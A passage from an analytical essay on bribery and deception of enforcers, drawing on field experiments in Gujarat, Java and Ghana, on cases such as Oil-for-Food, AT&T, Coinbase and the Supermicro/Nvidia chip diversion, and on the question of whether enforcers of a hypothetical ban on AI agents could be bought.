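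The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed a plant's behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

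### Which part of the Gujarat reform did the work

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new rules got all four. It does rule out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest auditors. Nine firms in the first year and fifteen in the second audited plants in both groups at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one that had hired it directly.

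This comparison also suggests that money alone did not make the auditors honest. A firm that earned more from its assigned plants could have spent some of the extra money on better measurements at every plant it audited, but it kept skewing its reports for the clients who chose it.

The accuracy bonus probably helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling slowly as the plants cleaned up, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This compares one year with the next, so another change at the same time could explain part of the jump. The bonus can't explain the more truthful reporting in the first year, when auditors' pay didn't yet depend on their accuracy.

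There is also tentative evidence that the rechecks helped. When the colleges began to recheck plants under the old system, firms that had just had a client rechecked became more accurate at plants under that system, presumably because they realised their work might be checked.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depend on one another. If the regulator raised the fee without rechecks, an auditor could keep the extra money or return some of it to the plant. With rechecks alone, the auditor would still depend on a client who prefers a lenient report. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were still too low to pay for the tests. The results are consistent with this argument, but testing it would require a larger experiment that gave different plants different parts of the package.

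The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimate the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. However, they observed the reform for only two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Announced audits of village roads in Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied officials who handled the money themselves, unlike the Gujarat auditors, who reported on other people's conduct. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road. A national programme gave each village a grant, typically about $8,800, and an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. The corruption was mostly theft from the project, sometimes with the help of a supplier who wrote a false receipt.

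Government auditors normally visited about 4% of these projects. Olken arranged for them to visit every project in 283 of the villages, chosen at random by district, and told the villagers so before building started. The auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

To measure the theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also surveyed local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. His team also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost when nobody steals any.

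About 28% of the spending on the main materials and labour was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, and 19% was missing where an audit was certain. The estimated effect ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and the smallest estimate could be due to chance. Olken concludes that audits reduced missing spending by about 8 points. The reduction was no larger in villages that auditors had already visited during construction, so the announcement of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors ordered.

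Much theft remained even when everyone knew that the auditors were coming. Villages to which the auditors gave better marks for record-keeping had less money missing, so the auditors were not simply corrupt. They found fault in 90% of villages, but usually over procedure, such as a missing receipt or a skipped step in the purchasing rules, and they seldom had evidence that could convict anyone. An official who is certain to be audited can therefore still have little chance of losing anything.

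Voters could punish village heads when the courts did not. In audited villages where the head faced an election within two years, missing spending fell to an estimated 6%. Audits had less effect where the next election was further away.

Audited projects gave more jobs to relatives of the people running them, and the auditors did not check hiring. The relatives may have been good workers, but Olken treats the increase as suggestive evidence that officials replaced one kind of corruption with another.

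He also tried to get villagers to watch the officials. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40%. The invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and their overall effect was small. Workers have a personal reason to complain about unpaid wages, while the loss from a thin layer of gravel is spread across the whole village. Anonymous comment forms reduced theft only when schools distributed them, because village officials could otherwise give them to their own supporters.

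### Why higher pay can fail

Ghana doubled the pay of its police in July 2010, partly to stop them from taking bribes on the roads, but did not give other officials a similar rise. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang studied truck drivers travelling between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. On more than 2,100 trips between 2006 and 2012, drivers wrote down every payment, who received it and how long the stop took. They paid an average of 27 bribes a trip. The average bribe in Ghana was just under a dollar.

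The researchers compared the Ghanaian police with customs officers on the same road, whose pay had not doubled. After the police pay rise, the police spent 19% longer trying to get a bribe and took 25% to 28% more at each stop, relative to customs officers. When the researchers added stops in Burkina Faso and compared payments by the same truck, the increase in payments was 34%.

After the pay rise, police let 19% of trucks through without payment, up from 10%. But drivers still paid the police more in total, and DRG Links' *Do higher salaries reduce corruption?*, a summary of the research, reports that the police stopped more trucks.

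In the basic economic model, higher pay deters bribery only if officers who take bribes risk losing that pay, and Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang describe no increase in supervision alongside the raise. But the model can't explain why bribes grew.

They suggest that the raise changed what officers thought they ought to earn, an idea they credit to Kofi, a taxi driver in Accra. He thought policemen had become "more important" people and now needed an important person's income. This is plausible, but the trucking data show only what the police did. Stops could also have become longer because drivers who knew about the raise argued harder, although that should have made the bribes smaller.

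The data cover only trucks whose papers were in order, about a third of long-distance trucks on the route. Trucks without proper papers probably paid more. Because Ghana raised the pay of all its police at once, the result holds only if police and customs bribes would otherwise have followed the same trend. A randomized trial would not need that assumption.

Pay had a better result in Buenos Aires. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) examines the city's public hospitals during an anti-corruption campaign in 1996 and 1997. It tracks the prices hospitals paid for basic supplies that hardly differ in quality, because an official who takes kickbacks may accept an inflated price. Prices fell by 15% during the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10% below their level before the crackdown.

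Higher pay made no difference to prices in those first months, when the officials could expect the most intense auditing. Later, when auditing was presumably at an intermediate level, prices fell more where pay was higher. This is roughly what the basic model predicts.

The results from Ghana and Buenos Aires are therefore compatible. Higher pay helped in Buenos Aires, where audits put that pay at risk, but not on the road in Ghana, where police apparently faced no such risk. The Gujarat experiment fits this pattern but can't confirm it, because it introduced higher fees and rechecks for auditors at the same time.

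Comparisons between countries have not settled whether paying officials more reduces corruption. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank paper, describes the evidence as mixed, and *Money matters* calls the link between pay and corruption surprisingly weak. The World Bank paper lists Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2001) among the studies that associate higher pay with less corruption, while *Money matters* lists the same study among those that found a weak link or none. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because countries that pay officials well often also have better courts and auditors.

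### Training officers to value honesty

*Proud to Belong* (Harris, Borcan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tried to increase the guilt traffic police in Ghana would feel about cheating. The researchers randomly chose 21 of 32 police districts around Accra, and about half of the traffic officers in those districts attended two days of training in 2019. The officers discussed why they had joined the police and what a good officer would do, and the trainers encouraged them to see themselves as "Agents of Change".

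Twenty months later, the researchers phoned officers from both groups and asked each to flip a coin four times and report the number of tails. Each tail paid 10 cedis, nearly an hour's wage. Nobody could check an individual answer, but a group that reports more tails than chance can explain must include some liars. Officers from the trained districts cheated less.

Their behavior on the road is less clear. The researchers had planned to observe officers' dealings with minibus drivers, but the pandemic prevented this, so they used police records from the 17 districts where the two groups' figures were separate. Officers in the trained districts filed more cases in the first three months, and the courts there convicted more drivers and imposed more fines. After that, most of the effect disappeared.

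An officer who takes a bribe usually files no case, so the early increase in cases may reflect less bribery, but it may also reflect officers working harder. Cases may have declined later because drivers started to obey the law or because senior officers discouraged the change. Junior officers in the trained districts were less likely to be promoted than those elsewhere.

The training also had no reliable effect on officers' willingness to report colleagues. Several protections against bribery depend on such reports.

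### Drug income, violence and political control

The effect of income from an illegal trade on corruption is much harder to measure. Researchers cannot randomly assign drug money to places, so economists look for events that changed the trade in some places but not others, for reasons unrelated to how corrupt those places already were.

From late 2006, Mexico's conservative National Action Party (PAN), which held the presidency, led the campaign against drug traffickers. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) compares towns where PAN candidates for mayor narrowly won with towns where they narrowly lost, since such towns should be similar on average. Drug-related killings rose substantially after the narrow victories. The paper also uses a model of the cheapest routes to the American border to predict where traffickers would go if a PAN town became difficult to cross.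 Violence increased along those alternative routes too.

Dell argues that crackdowns weakened the local gang and rivals then fought for its territory. This resembles Snyder and Durán-Martínez's account of collapsing protection rackets, but the homicide figures don't show whether the previous mayor had sold protection. An honest mayor whose police simply became more active could set off the same fight.

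Drug seizures, which Dell used to check the predicted routes, have a similar problem when used to measure corruption. Bribed police may seize very little, or they may seize a great deal from their patron's rivals, as the police in Nayarit were in a position to do. An increase in seizures could mean that police had become more honest, that more drugs were passing through, or that a different gang was paying them.

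In *Scarcity without Leviathan*, Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020) found that when Colombia seized more cocaine, drug-related killings increased in Mexico, especially near crossing points into the United States. They argue that scarcity raised the price by more than it reduced sales, leaving traffickers more revenue to fight over. In the economic model of a crackdown, that extra revenue can also pay for larger bribes. But the study didn't measure bribery, and traffickers may choose violence because they can't buy reliable protection.

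These studies suggest that enforcement in one place can make trafficking more valuable and more violent somewhere else. They do not measure how much of any additional drug income goes to enforcers. The trials and the accounts found in Philadelphia are still better evidence on that question, although each covers only one business or one group of officials.

### How researchers measure corruption

Researchers get the most reliable figures when they can measure the same thing twice, once through the official and once independently. Nobody has to confess, and the comparison can reveal corruption that left no written record, such as when a road contains too little gravel. But a false figure does not prove that anyone paid for it. A Gujarat auditor who stayed at home and invented his readings saved money, and his report looked the same as one that someone had paid for.

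| Study | What the researchers measured | What could be missing or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues, Gujarat | Auditors' readings against independent ones | The motive for a false reading, and plants that ran cleaner on days when they expected the auditor |
| Olken, Java | Claimed against estimated cost of a road | Jobs for relatives, and theft above village level |
| Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, Ghana | Payments and delays recorded by drivers | Trucks without proper papers |
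| Di Tella and Schargrodsky, Buenos Aires | Prices of basic hospital supplies | Careless buying that looks like corruption |
| Harris and colleagues, Ghana | Reported coin flips, court cases and fines | Bribes on the road |
| Dell, Mexico | Killings and drug seizures | Payments to officials |

The driver records from West Africa are the only direct count of bribes in the table. Drivers can keep such records because they pay openly and often, and risk little by writing the payments down. A trafficker who bribes a minister would risk much more by keeping a record, and might make only two or three payments in a career.

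### From small bribes to very large ones

The main lessons about incentives should still hold when more money is involved. A larger bribe gives an auditor no new reason to report truthfully on the client who hired him, and higher pay still does little to reduce bribery if officials cannot lose that pay. If the same firm reports honestly for one plant and falsely for another, a background check on its staff will not show which report is accurate.

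The size of the effects probably does not carry over. The best auditors in Gujarat earned only $350 more per audit than the worst, which was a meaningful difference when the usual fee was $480. If the chance of detection is one in five, an enforcer must stand to lose four times the value of a bribe before it makes financial sense to refuse it. At that rate, García Luna would have needed to stand to lose $20 million to outweigh the $5 million that Zambada described. If he stood to lose $500,000, his chance of detection would have had to be about 91%.

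Random checks also work better against a long series of small offences than against a single large one. If an auditor sells ten false readings, each with a one in five chance of a recheck, the chance that at least one is rechecked is about 89%. An official who sells a single decision faces that 20% risk only once, and the bribe can be large enough to retire on. When there are only a few such decisions, though, the government can review them all. It would still need to find proof, which the auditors in Java usually failed to do even when they visited every road.

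A review also needs evidence that lasts until the reviewer arrives. In Gujarat, the colleges typically took their samples about ten days after the auditor, and the drain was still there. An official who warns a trafficker about a raid or quietly transfers an honest officer may leave nothing comparable to check, and some very large bribes pay for this kind of help.

The people who check for corruption also become targets. The owner of a small textile plant in Gujarat had limited means to corrupt an engineering college, and would have had to do it before the experiment ended. A trafficking organisation has more money and more time, and can threaten the reviewer or his family. None of the experiments on auditors, roads or training tested checks under that kind of pressure. Pulejo and Querubín's evidence from Mexico suggests that a reform that makes officials harder to bribe may also need to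 protect them.

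## Recent cases of bribed or deceived inspectors and technology company staff

Some inspectors and technology staff have received offers far larger than any in the field experiments, and some of them took the money. In other cases the offender fooled an honest inspector, or the person responsible for a check was an offender himself.

| Case | Who was responsible for the check | Bought, deceived or an offender | State of the evidence |
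|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker *Essex*, Iraq, 2001 | A private inspector working for the UN | Bought | Finding of an inquiry, which the inspector denied |
| Weapons inspections, Iraq, 1990s | The head of the UN inspectors | Refused a bribe | His own account |
| AT&T, 2012–2017 | Call-centre staff | Bought | Guilty pleas |
| Coinbase, 2025 | Customer support contractors | Bought | The company's own disclosure |
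| Supermicro, United States | Company auditors and a government officer | Deceived, allegedly with executives' help | One guilty plea, one denial, one fugitive |
| Supermicro and Nvidia, Taiwan | Sales staff of both companies | Allegedly offenders | Charges |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Company security staff | Deceived by an engineer | Conviction by a jury |

### An oil inspector paid by Iraq

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, UN sanctions banned it from selling oil. From 1996 the Oil-for-Food Programme let it sell approved amounts. The money went into a UN-controlled account, mainly to buy food and medicine. Any oil sold outside the programme brought in cash that Saddam Hussein's government could spend as it liked.

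The UN hired a Dutch company, Saybolt, to monitor the shipments. Mina al-Bakr, a loading platform in the Gulf, had no meters, so the only way to find out how much oil a tanker had taken was to measure it on board afterwards. Saybolt's team did this, led in 2001 by a Portuguese inspector, Armando Carlos Oliveira.

The tanker *Essex* called there in May and August 2001. Each time, it loaded the 1.8 million barrels that the UN had approved, the inspectors measured them, and then loading resumed. The *Report on Programme Manipulation* (2005), by the Independent Inquiry Committee led by the former American central banker Paul Volcker, reproduces forms that recorded the full cargoes as 2,027,622 and 2,059,076 barrels, about 487,000 more in total than the UN had approved. A US Senate panel had published similar figures earlier in 2005, which Probe International (2005) reported as half a million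 barrels worth $9 million.

The Committee found that Iraq paid Oliveira $105,819 to keep quiet. That was about 1.2% of the oil's value, or 22 cents a barrel. Iraq had also agreed to give him 2% of the proceeds, which would have added roughly $180,000 if he received it on top of the cash.

Oliveira always denied taking bribes or knowing about the extra oil. The evidence against him included statements by Iraq's former oil minister and unusually explicit documents. The exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The United Nations' Management and Oversight of the Oil-for-Food Program* (2005) include an Iraqi memo describing the bribe, the minister's letter ordering its payment and a spreadsheet of the payments. Like the bootleggers' accounts from Philadelphia, these records show only what the payer wrote down. The bank evidence was limited to a $5,000 cash deposit in Lisbon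 in March 2002, just after Oliveira left Iraq. He said he often travelled with such sums, but another Saybolt inspector told the Committee that nobody needed that much cash on an isolated platform.

The UN learned of the scheme on 9 October 2001, when it received a written statement and copies of the loading documents from the ship's captain, Theofanis Chiladakis. UN officials passed his allegations to Saybolt, which investigated its own team. Within about a week, Saybolt finished a report that cleared Oliveira, relying largely on his denials. The UN office in charge of the programme adopted this finding, although a UN lawyer warned that the UN had to investigate the matter itself, including Saybolt's conduct.

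An earlier report by Volcker's inquiry had found that the head of that office, Benon Sevan, asked the Iraqi government to allocate oil to a trader he knew. The report called this a "grave and continuing conflict of interest". Sevan denied wrongdoing. When the captain's allegations arrived, he waited nearly two weeks, until Iraq had replied, before telling the Security Council committee that supervised the sanctions. This may have been ordinary diplomatic caution, but it let the accused government learn the details before the governments enforcing the sanctions did.

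The captain's disclosure led the authorities in Curaçao to hold the second cargo when the *Essex* arrived in late October. By then Iraq had received €4.2 million for the first load and €5.2 million for the second. Oliveira received $19,700 of his money in March 2002, months after Saybolt had cleared him. He stayed with the company until February 2005, when it suspended him over the new evidence and he resigned. By October 2005, no country had charged anyone over the *Essex*.

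Oliveira in effect claimed that he had been deceived, and Saybolt accepted this in 2001. A bribed inspector can nearly always make this claim, because an honest inspector who missed the extra oil would have filed the same report. Evidence from the people who paid eventually distinguished bribery from deception, but investigators obtained most of it only after Saddam's government had fallen.

### The bribe that Rolf Ekéus said he refused

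Iraq had apparently tried to bribe a much more senior inspector some years before. Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, led the UN's search for Iraq's banned weapons from 1991 to 1997. In 2005 he told Reuters that Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, had offered him money for a favourable report and that he had refused.

The amount is uncertain. Ekéus said "a couple of million", which a newspaper story reproduced in Outside the Beltway's *Saddam Tried to Bribe WMD Inspectors* reported as $2 million. Fox News reported that the regime had offered "millions" to Ekéus and other UN officials. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, who also said he had the story from Ekéus, gave the figure as $1.5 million. All these versions rest on Ekéus's memory of a private conversation, so they do not confirm one another. Ekéus said he had told Volcker's investigators about it.

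The $2 million offer was about 19 times what Oliveira received, but it would have been cheap for Iraq. A clean report could have helped end sanctions that were costing the country billions of dollars a year in lost oil sales.

A false report by Ekéus would also have been harder to maintain than the false reading on the oil platform at Mina al-Bakr, which one team leader's silence kept hidden until the captain spoke up. Ekéus led teams of specialists from many countries, who would have known what they had found, and several governments were collecting their own intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Aziz would probably have needed to bribe more people or persuade Ekéus to overrule his specialists in public.

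The refusal may reflect Ekéus's character as much as his position. Refused offers are also more likely to become public than accepted ones.

### Bribed staff at AT&T and Coinbase

Private companies also employ people who decide who gets access to something valuable. AT&T, an American telephone company, sold phones in instalments and locked them to its network until customers had finished paying. Staff at its call centre in Bothell, near Seattle, could remove the lock. From 2012, Muhammad Fahd bribed some of them to unlock phones for people who did not qualify.

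He first approached employees through Facebook, according to The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network*. He then paid some early recruits to identify colleagues who would also take bribes (U.S. Secret Service, 2019). Recruiting through insiders reduces the risk of being reported, which the economic models treat as fixed. An outsider who writes to five strangers in a call centre may well reach one who reports him, but a colleague has a much better idea of who needs money and who can keep a secret.

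Fahd later paid employees to install malicious software on the company's network, which let him unlock phones from Pakistan. A bribed customs inspector can let trucks through only while on duty, but this software could keep working after the employees had gone home. A search for dishonest unlocking decisions by staff would also have missed the phones Fahd unlocked himself.

The scheme unlocked nearly two million phones over seven years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme* puts AT&T's losses at more than $200 million. In 2021 a judge sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison, noting that he had continued the scheme even after he knew he was under investigation.

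Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed customer support contractors outside the United States to copy the personal details of a small share of its customers. The criminals wanted the data to pose as Coinbase and talk customers into sending them money. They also demanded $20 million from the company in exchange for not publishing the data. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest. It estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

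In the preceding months, Coinbase's monitoring had caught some of these workers looking at records they did not need for their work, and the company had dismissed them. But it recognised the incidents as one campaign only when the ransom demand arrived. Monitoring can therefore catch individual bribed employees but do little to stop the person bribing them, who only has to find replacements.

### What the bribes were worth

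Fahd paid three AT&T workers $922,000 between 2012 and 2017, according to AP's *Man sentenced to 12 years in $200 million phone-fraud scheme*. That averages about $307,000 each, or some $61,000 a year if he spread the payments evenly. The typical American customer service worker then earned a little over $30,000 a year, so the bribes were probably worth about twice a worker's salary. Under the honesty condition, a worker who stood to lose a year's pay of $32,000 would refuse $61,000 only if the chance of detection that year was at least about 66%.

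These bribes were small compared with what Fahd could earn from them. The Record reports that bribes to all employees totaled more than $1 million, or about 53 cents a phone. AT&T lost about $106 a phone. Much of that loss went to customers who stopped paying for their phones, not to Fahd, but even if he had charged them only $5 a phone, he would have taken in nearly ten times what he spent on bribes.

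Oliveira's price was similarly low. Assuming an inspector's salary of $50,000 a year, $105,819 would be about two years' pay. Refusing it would have been worthwhile financially only if he stood to lose about $423,000 with a 20% chance of detection, or about $2 million with a 5% chance. Very few inspectors have a job worth that much to them. The alleged payments to García Luna were far larger in dollars but also small compared with the cartel's reported revenue.

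In each case the bribe was large compared with the enforcer's pay but small compared with what it protected. The small size of the bribes relative to what they protected is easy to explain at AT&T, where Fahd could choose among many employees with the same access, so none could hold out for much more than the others. It is harder to explain at Mina al-Bakr, because Oliveira led the only team that measured the oil, and the bargaining model predicts that an inspector in that position can ask for much more. He may not have known what the cargo was worth to Iraq. He also lived and worked where the people bribing him controlled the police and the border, and the oil minister arranged for him to leave with the cash.

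The Coinbase contractors were probably even cheaper to bribe. Some worked in India, where call-centre workers often earn only a few thousand dollars a year, so a bribe that would hardly interest an engineer in California could exceed their annual salary. A company that moves sensitive work to lower-paid staff may also make bribery cheaper.

### Dummy servers and a "friendly" auditor

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The government checks some shipments, but it relies heavily on manufacturers to find out who their customers are. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside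 contractor.

Prosecutors allege that the three used a company in Southeast Asia as a false customer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 and allegedly sent many of them on to China. The $2.5 billion often quoted as the amount smuggled is the total of these orders. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million definitely reached China, a figure that covers only a few weeks in April and May 2025.

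As orders grew, the Supermicro team responsible for compliance with export rules put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to have the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly worked with the customer's executives to control what auditors could see, helped produce false leases for data-centre space, and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

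The "friendly" auditor may have been bribed, may have been a colleague who preferred not to annoy a co-founder of the company, or may simply have been easy-going. DigiTimes also reports that one defendant coordinated with such an auditor to avoid scrutiny of the data centres, but neither account mentions a payment. If there was none, the arrangement is closer to capture than to bribery, and a search of the auditor's bank account would not reveal it.

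The other auditors were apparently honest, since the defendants allegedly tried to fool them by filling the customer's warehouses with thousands of non-working copies of the servers, so that the equipment would seem to be still there. Such copies can also be used with a friendly auditor, who may count the boxes without asking anyone to switch a server on.

Supermicro's auditors saw some of the copies in August 2025. That December, according to the indictment, Sun helped prepare some of the same copies for an inspection by the Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the department's officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. In this part of the case, the government's inspector was the target of the deception, and nobody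 has suggested that he or she took money.

News of other arrests does not seem to have discouraged the defendants much. Fortune (2026) quotes messages from the indictment in which an executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure the executive, then went back to asking about orders. In August 2025 a broker sent him a government announcement of further arrests. He replied with a row of sobbing emojis and, prosecutors say, kept working with Chang and Sun. If prosecutors are reading the messages correctly, Liaw knew he could be caught and still judged the business worth the risk.

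Liaw would also have needed a bribe less than most people in these cases. Prosecutors say the purpose was to drive sales, and he was a co-founder and senior executive of the company making those sales. Supermicro says it was a victim. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the accused had broken company policy and evaded its controls, and Supermicro (2026) noted that it is not a defendant. After an independent review, the company said in August that its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who had left by then.

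### Where the American case stands

Only Sun has admitted guilt. He and Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) and Tom's Hardware reported. On 8 October Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls and obstruction of justice. The conviction of a Supermicro contractor described in some reports follows from this plea, and no jury has heard the evidence. Sun's sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, according to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

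After Sun's plea, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Liaw still denied the charges. He is free on a $5 million bond. His trial was due to begin on 2 November, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it was delayed until March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. Chang has not appeared in court.

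Sun reached an agreement with prosecutors and could become a witness against Liaw. A jury would then have to consider whether the hope of a shorter sentence had shaped his testimony, as juries did with the traffickers who testified against García Luna and Hernández. But this jury would have more evidence to check it against, including camera footage, company emails about the audits and messages the defendants thought were private.

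### When sales staff do the inspecting

In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, brought a separate case involving servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips and a small Taiwanese reseller, Flying Tiger Technology. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists eight defendants, including a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at Supermicro's. The Korea Times (2026) reports nine defendants, evidently because it includes a businessman charged in a related case.

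Nvidia and Supermicro had fairly strict rules on paper. Buyers had to be on Nvidia's approved list and say who would use the servers and for what, and they could not resell them. For any order of more than eight servers, staff from both companies had to visit the site. But some of these staff were salespeople, who could lose a sale if they found a problem. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had a similar conflict when the factories paid their fees.

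Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers and said they would go in a data centre run by Chief Telecom. Prosecutors say the defendants knew that the site had too little electricity and bandwidth for that many. The Nvidia manager allegedly asked his company to approve the order anyway and told it that the required verification was complete. As Focus Taiwan describes it, the main deception was this false report that the check had taken place, which is simpler than filling a warehouse with dummy servers. Some other accounts call it a staged audit.

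If the allegation is true, the Nvidia manager was an offender and his own employer was deceived. It's not clear what he gained. Prosecutors say one of Supermicro's sales managers agreed to share the proceeds of a sale with the other, but Focus Taiwan mentions no payment to the Nvidia manager. He could have been bribed, or he could have wanted credit for a large order.

The reseller's head, who is still at large, allegedly received more than $21.2 million from the resale of 74 servers, or about $286,000 for each one. Some of that may have covered costs, but a tenth of the money from a single server would still be a substantial bribe for most office workers in Taiwan. The authorities seized another 56 servers that had not yet left the island.

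Selling the servers to China was not itself a crime in Taiwan. Prosecutors instead charged the defendants with forgery and breach of trust, which treats the matter as a wrong against the companies. They are seeking prison terms of up to five years for seven defendants. In the American case, conspiring to break the export rules carries a maximum of 20 years by itself. A smuggling network operating in several countries can therefore recruit helpers where the penalty is lowest.

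Nvidia did not immediately answer questions about the Taiwanese charges. Patel reports that the company has repeatedly said it follows the export rules and cannot see where hardware goes after it leaves authorised channels. This reasonably answers the American case, where the servers allegedly disappeared after delivery to a customer that Supermicro had approved. It answers the Taiwanese case less well, because the alleged lie came from Nvidia's own office before the order was approved.

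None of the charges in the two cases alleges a bribe to a government export official. This is weak evidence that such officials are honest, since successful bribes rarely come to light. But the cases suggest why a smuggler might not bother to bribe an official. A company's sales staff can approve the order, and they see the customer far more often than any government inspector does. They may also want the sale to go through, which makes them easier to persuade.

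### Theft by AI laboratory staff

Employees of AI companies can also take valuable technology without anyone's help. Between 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who worked on the systems that run the company's AI data centres, copied hundreds of confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's chips and the software that links thousands of them together, but did not include the weights of its AI models. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

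Ding deceived Google's security staff for more than a year. When they noticed some of his uploads in December 2023, he said that he had only wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had kept nothing. The company then discovered that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own AI start-up. It also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at an office entrance in the United States while Ding was in China. Prosecutors did not say that Ding had paid the colleague, who may have thought he was helping a friend hide a long holiday.

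Money was part of Ding's motive, but nobody bribed him the way Fahd bribed AT&T staff. A Chinese start-up had offered to make him its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. That salary, about $178,000 a year, was probably no more than he earned at Google, but the shares, and later a company of his own, could have been worth far more. He had also applied to a Chinese government programme for technical talent and written about helping China build computing power to match the world's best. The jury evidently accepted that he meant to benefit the Chinese state, since economic espionage requires that intent.

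This mixture of motives makes the wage premium a poor guide to what a laboratory employee will do. Even if Google had paid Ding more, he would still have had a reason to leave with the files if he thought they could make him the founder of a successful company. No particular salary would be sure to keep an employee loyal if he wants a rival's job or his country's approval.

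## Whether the enforcers of a ban on AI agents could be bought

Because no government has banned AI agents, the case for expecting the enforcers of such a ban to take bribes is an argument by analogy from alcohol, drugs and the recent technology cases. It has four premises:

1. A ban on agents would leave a large profit to anyone who evaded it.
2. Evaders would need help or silence from particular enforcers.
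3. Evaders could offer those enforcers more than they would expect to lose by accepting.
4. Enough enforcers would accept for the ban to fail.

The reasoning about profit and price comes from economists such as Becker and Stigler, who were writing about ordinary law enforcement, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous research. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties would not trust one another. In a post defending it, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the proposal, discusses lobbying, secret research abroad and the emigration of researchers. The post does not mention bribery, so the idea that offenders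 would bribe the enforcers is an inference from the older cases.

### What a company could earn by evading the ban

AI companies' present revenue is a poor guide to this profit. It includes income from services that would remain legal, and it is counted before subtracting the cost of chips, electricity and staff. It also comes from selling openly to large numbers of customers, whom a company could hardly serve in secret.

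In an invented example, a company takes in $10 billion a year, $3 billion of it from agents. After a ban, customers who accounted for a tenth of the agent revenue are willing to break the law, and they pay three times the old price because agents are now scarce. The company takes in $900 million from them. It spends $250 million serving them and $150 million hiding the work, which leaves a profit of $500 million from evading the ban. That is a twentieth of the company's revenue before the ban, but it would still be enough to pay a great many bribes.

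Present revenue could also understate the profits from evading a ban, because the evader might not be an AI company. An insurance firm that sold no AI would save $80 million a year if it secretly used agents to do the work of 1,000 employees who each cost $100,000 a year, and spent $20,000 a year on computing for each job.

Demand for agents may fall more readily than demand for alcohol or cocaine. A firm that cannot get an agent can hire people or use a narrower AI service, and many firms would probably do so if agents became expensive or risky. Stricter enforcement would then reduce evaders' revenue, whereas it might increase a smuggler's. Nobody has measured this, since agents are legal and fairly new.

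The evidence is stronger for chips. Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, told a commission that advises the US Congress in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of AI chips past American export controls. A narrow restriction on who may buy the chips has therefore already created a large illegal trade. Lohn added that the US loosened the controls in late 2025, but China had still bought none of the newly permitted chips by April 2026. The Chinese government apparently preferred to support its own chip makers, which suggests that a government can reduce demand as well as supply.

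### What an enforcer might cost

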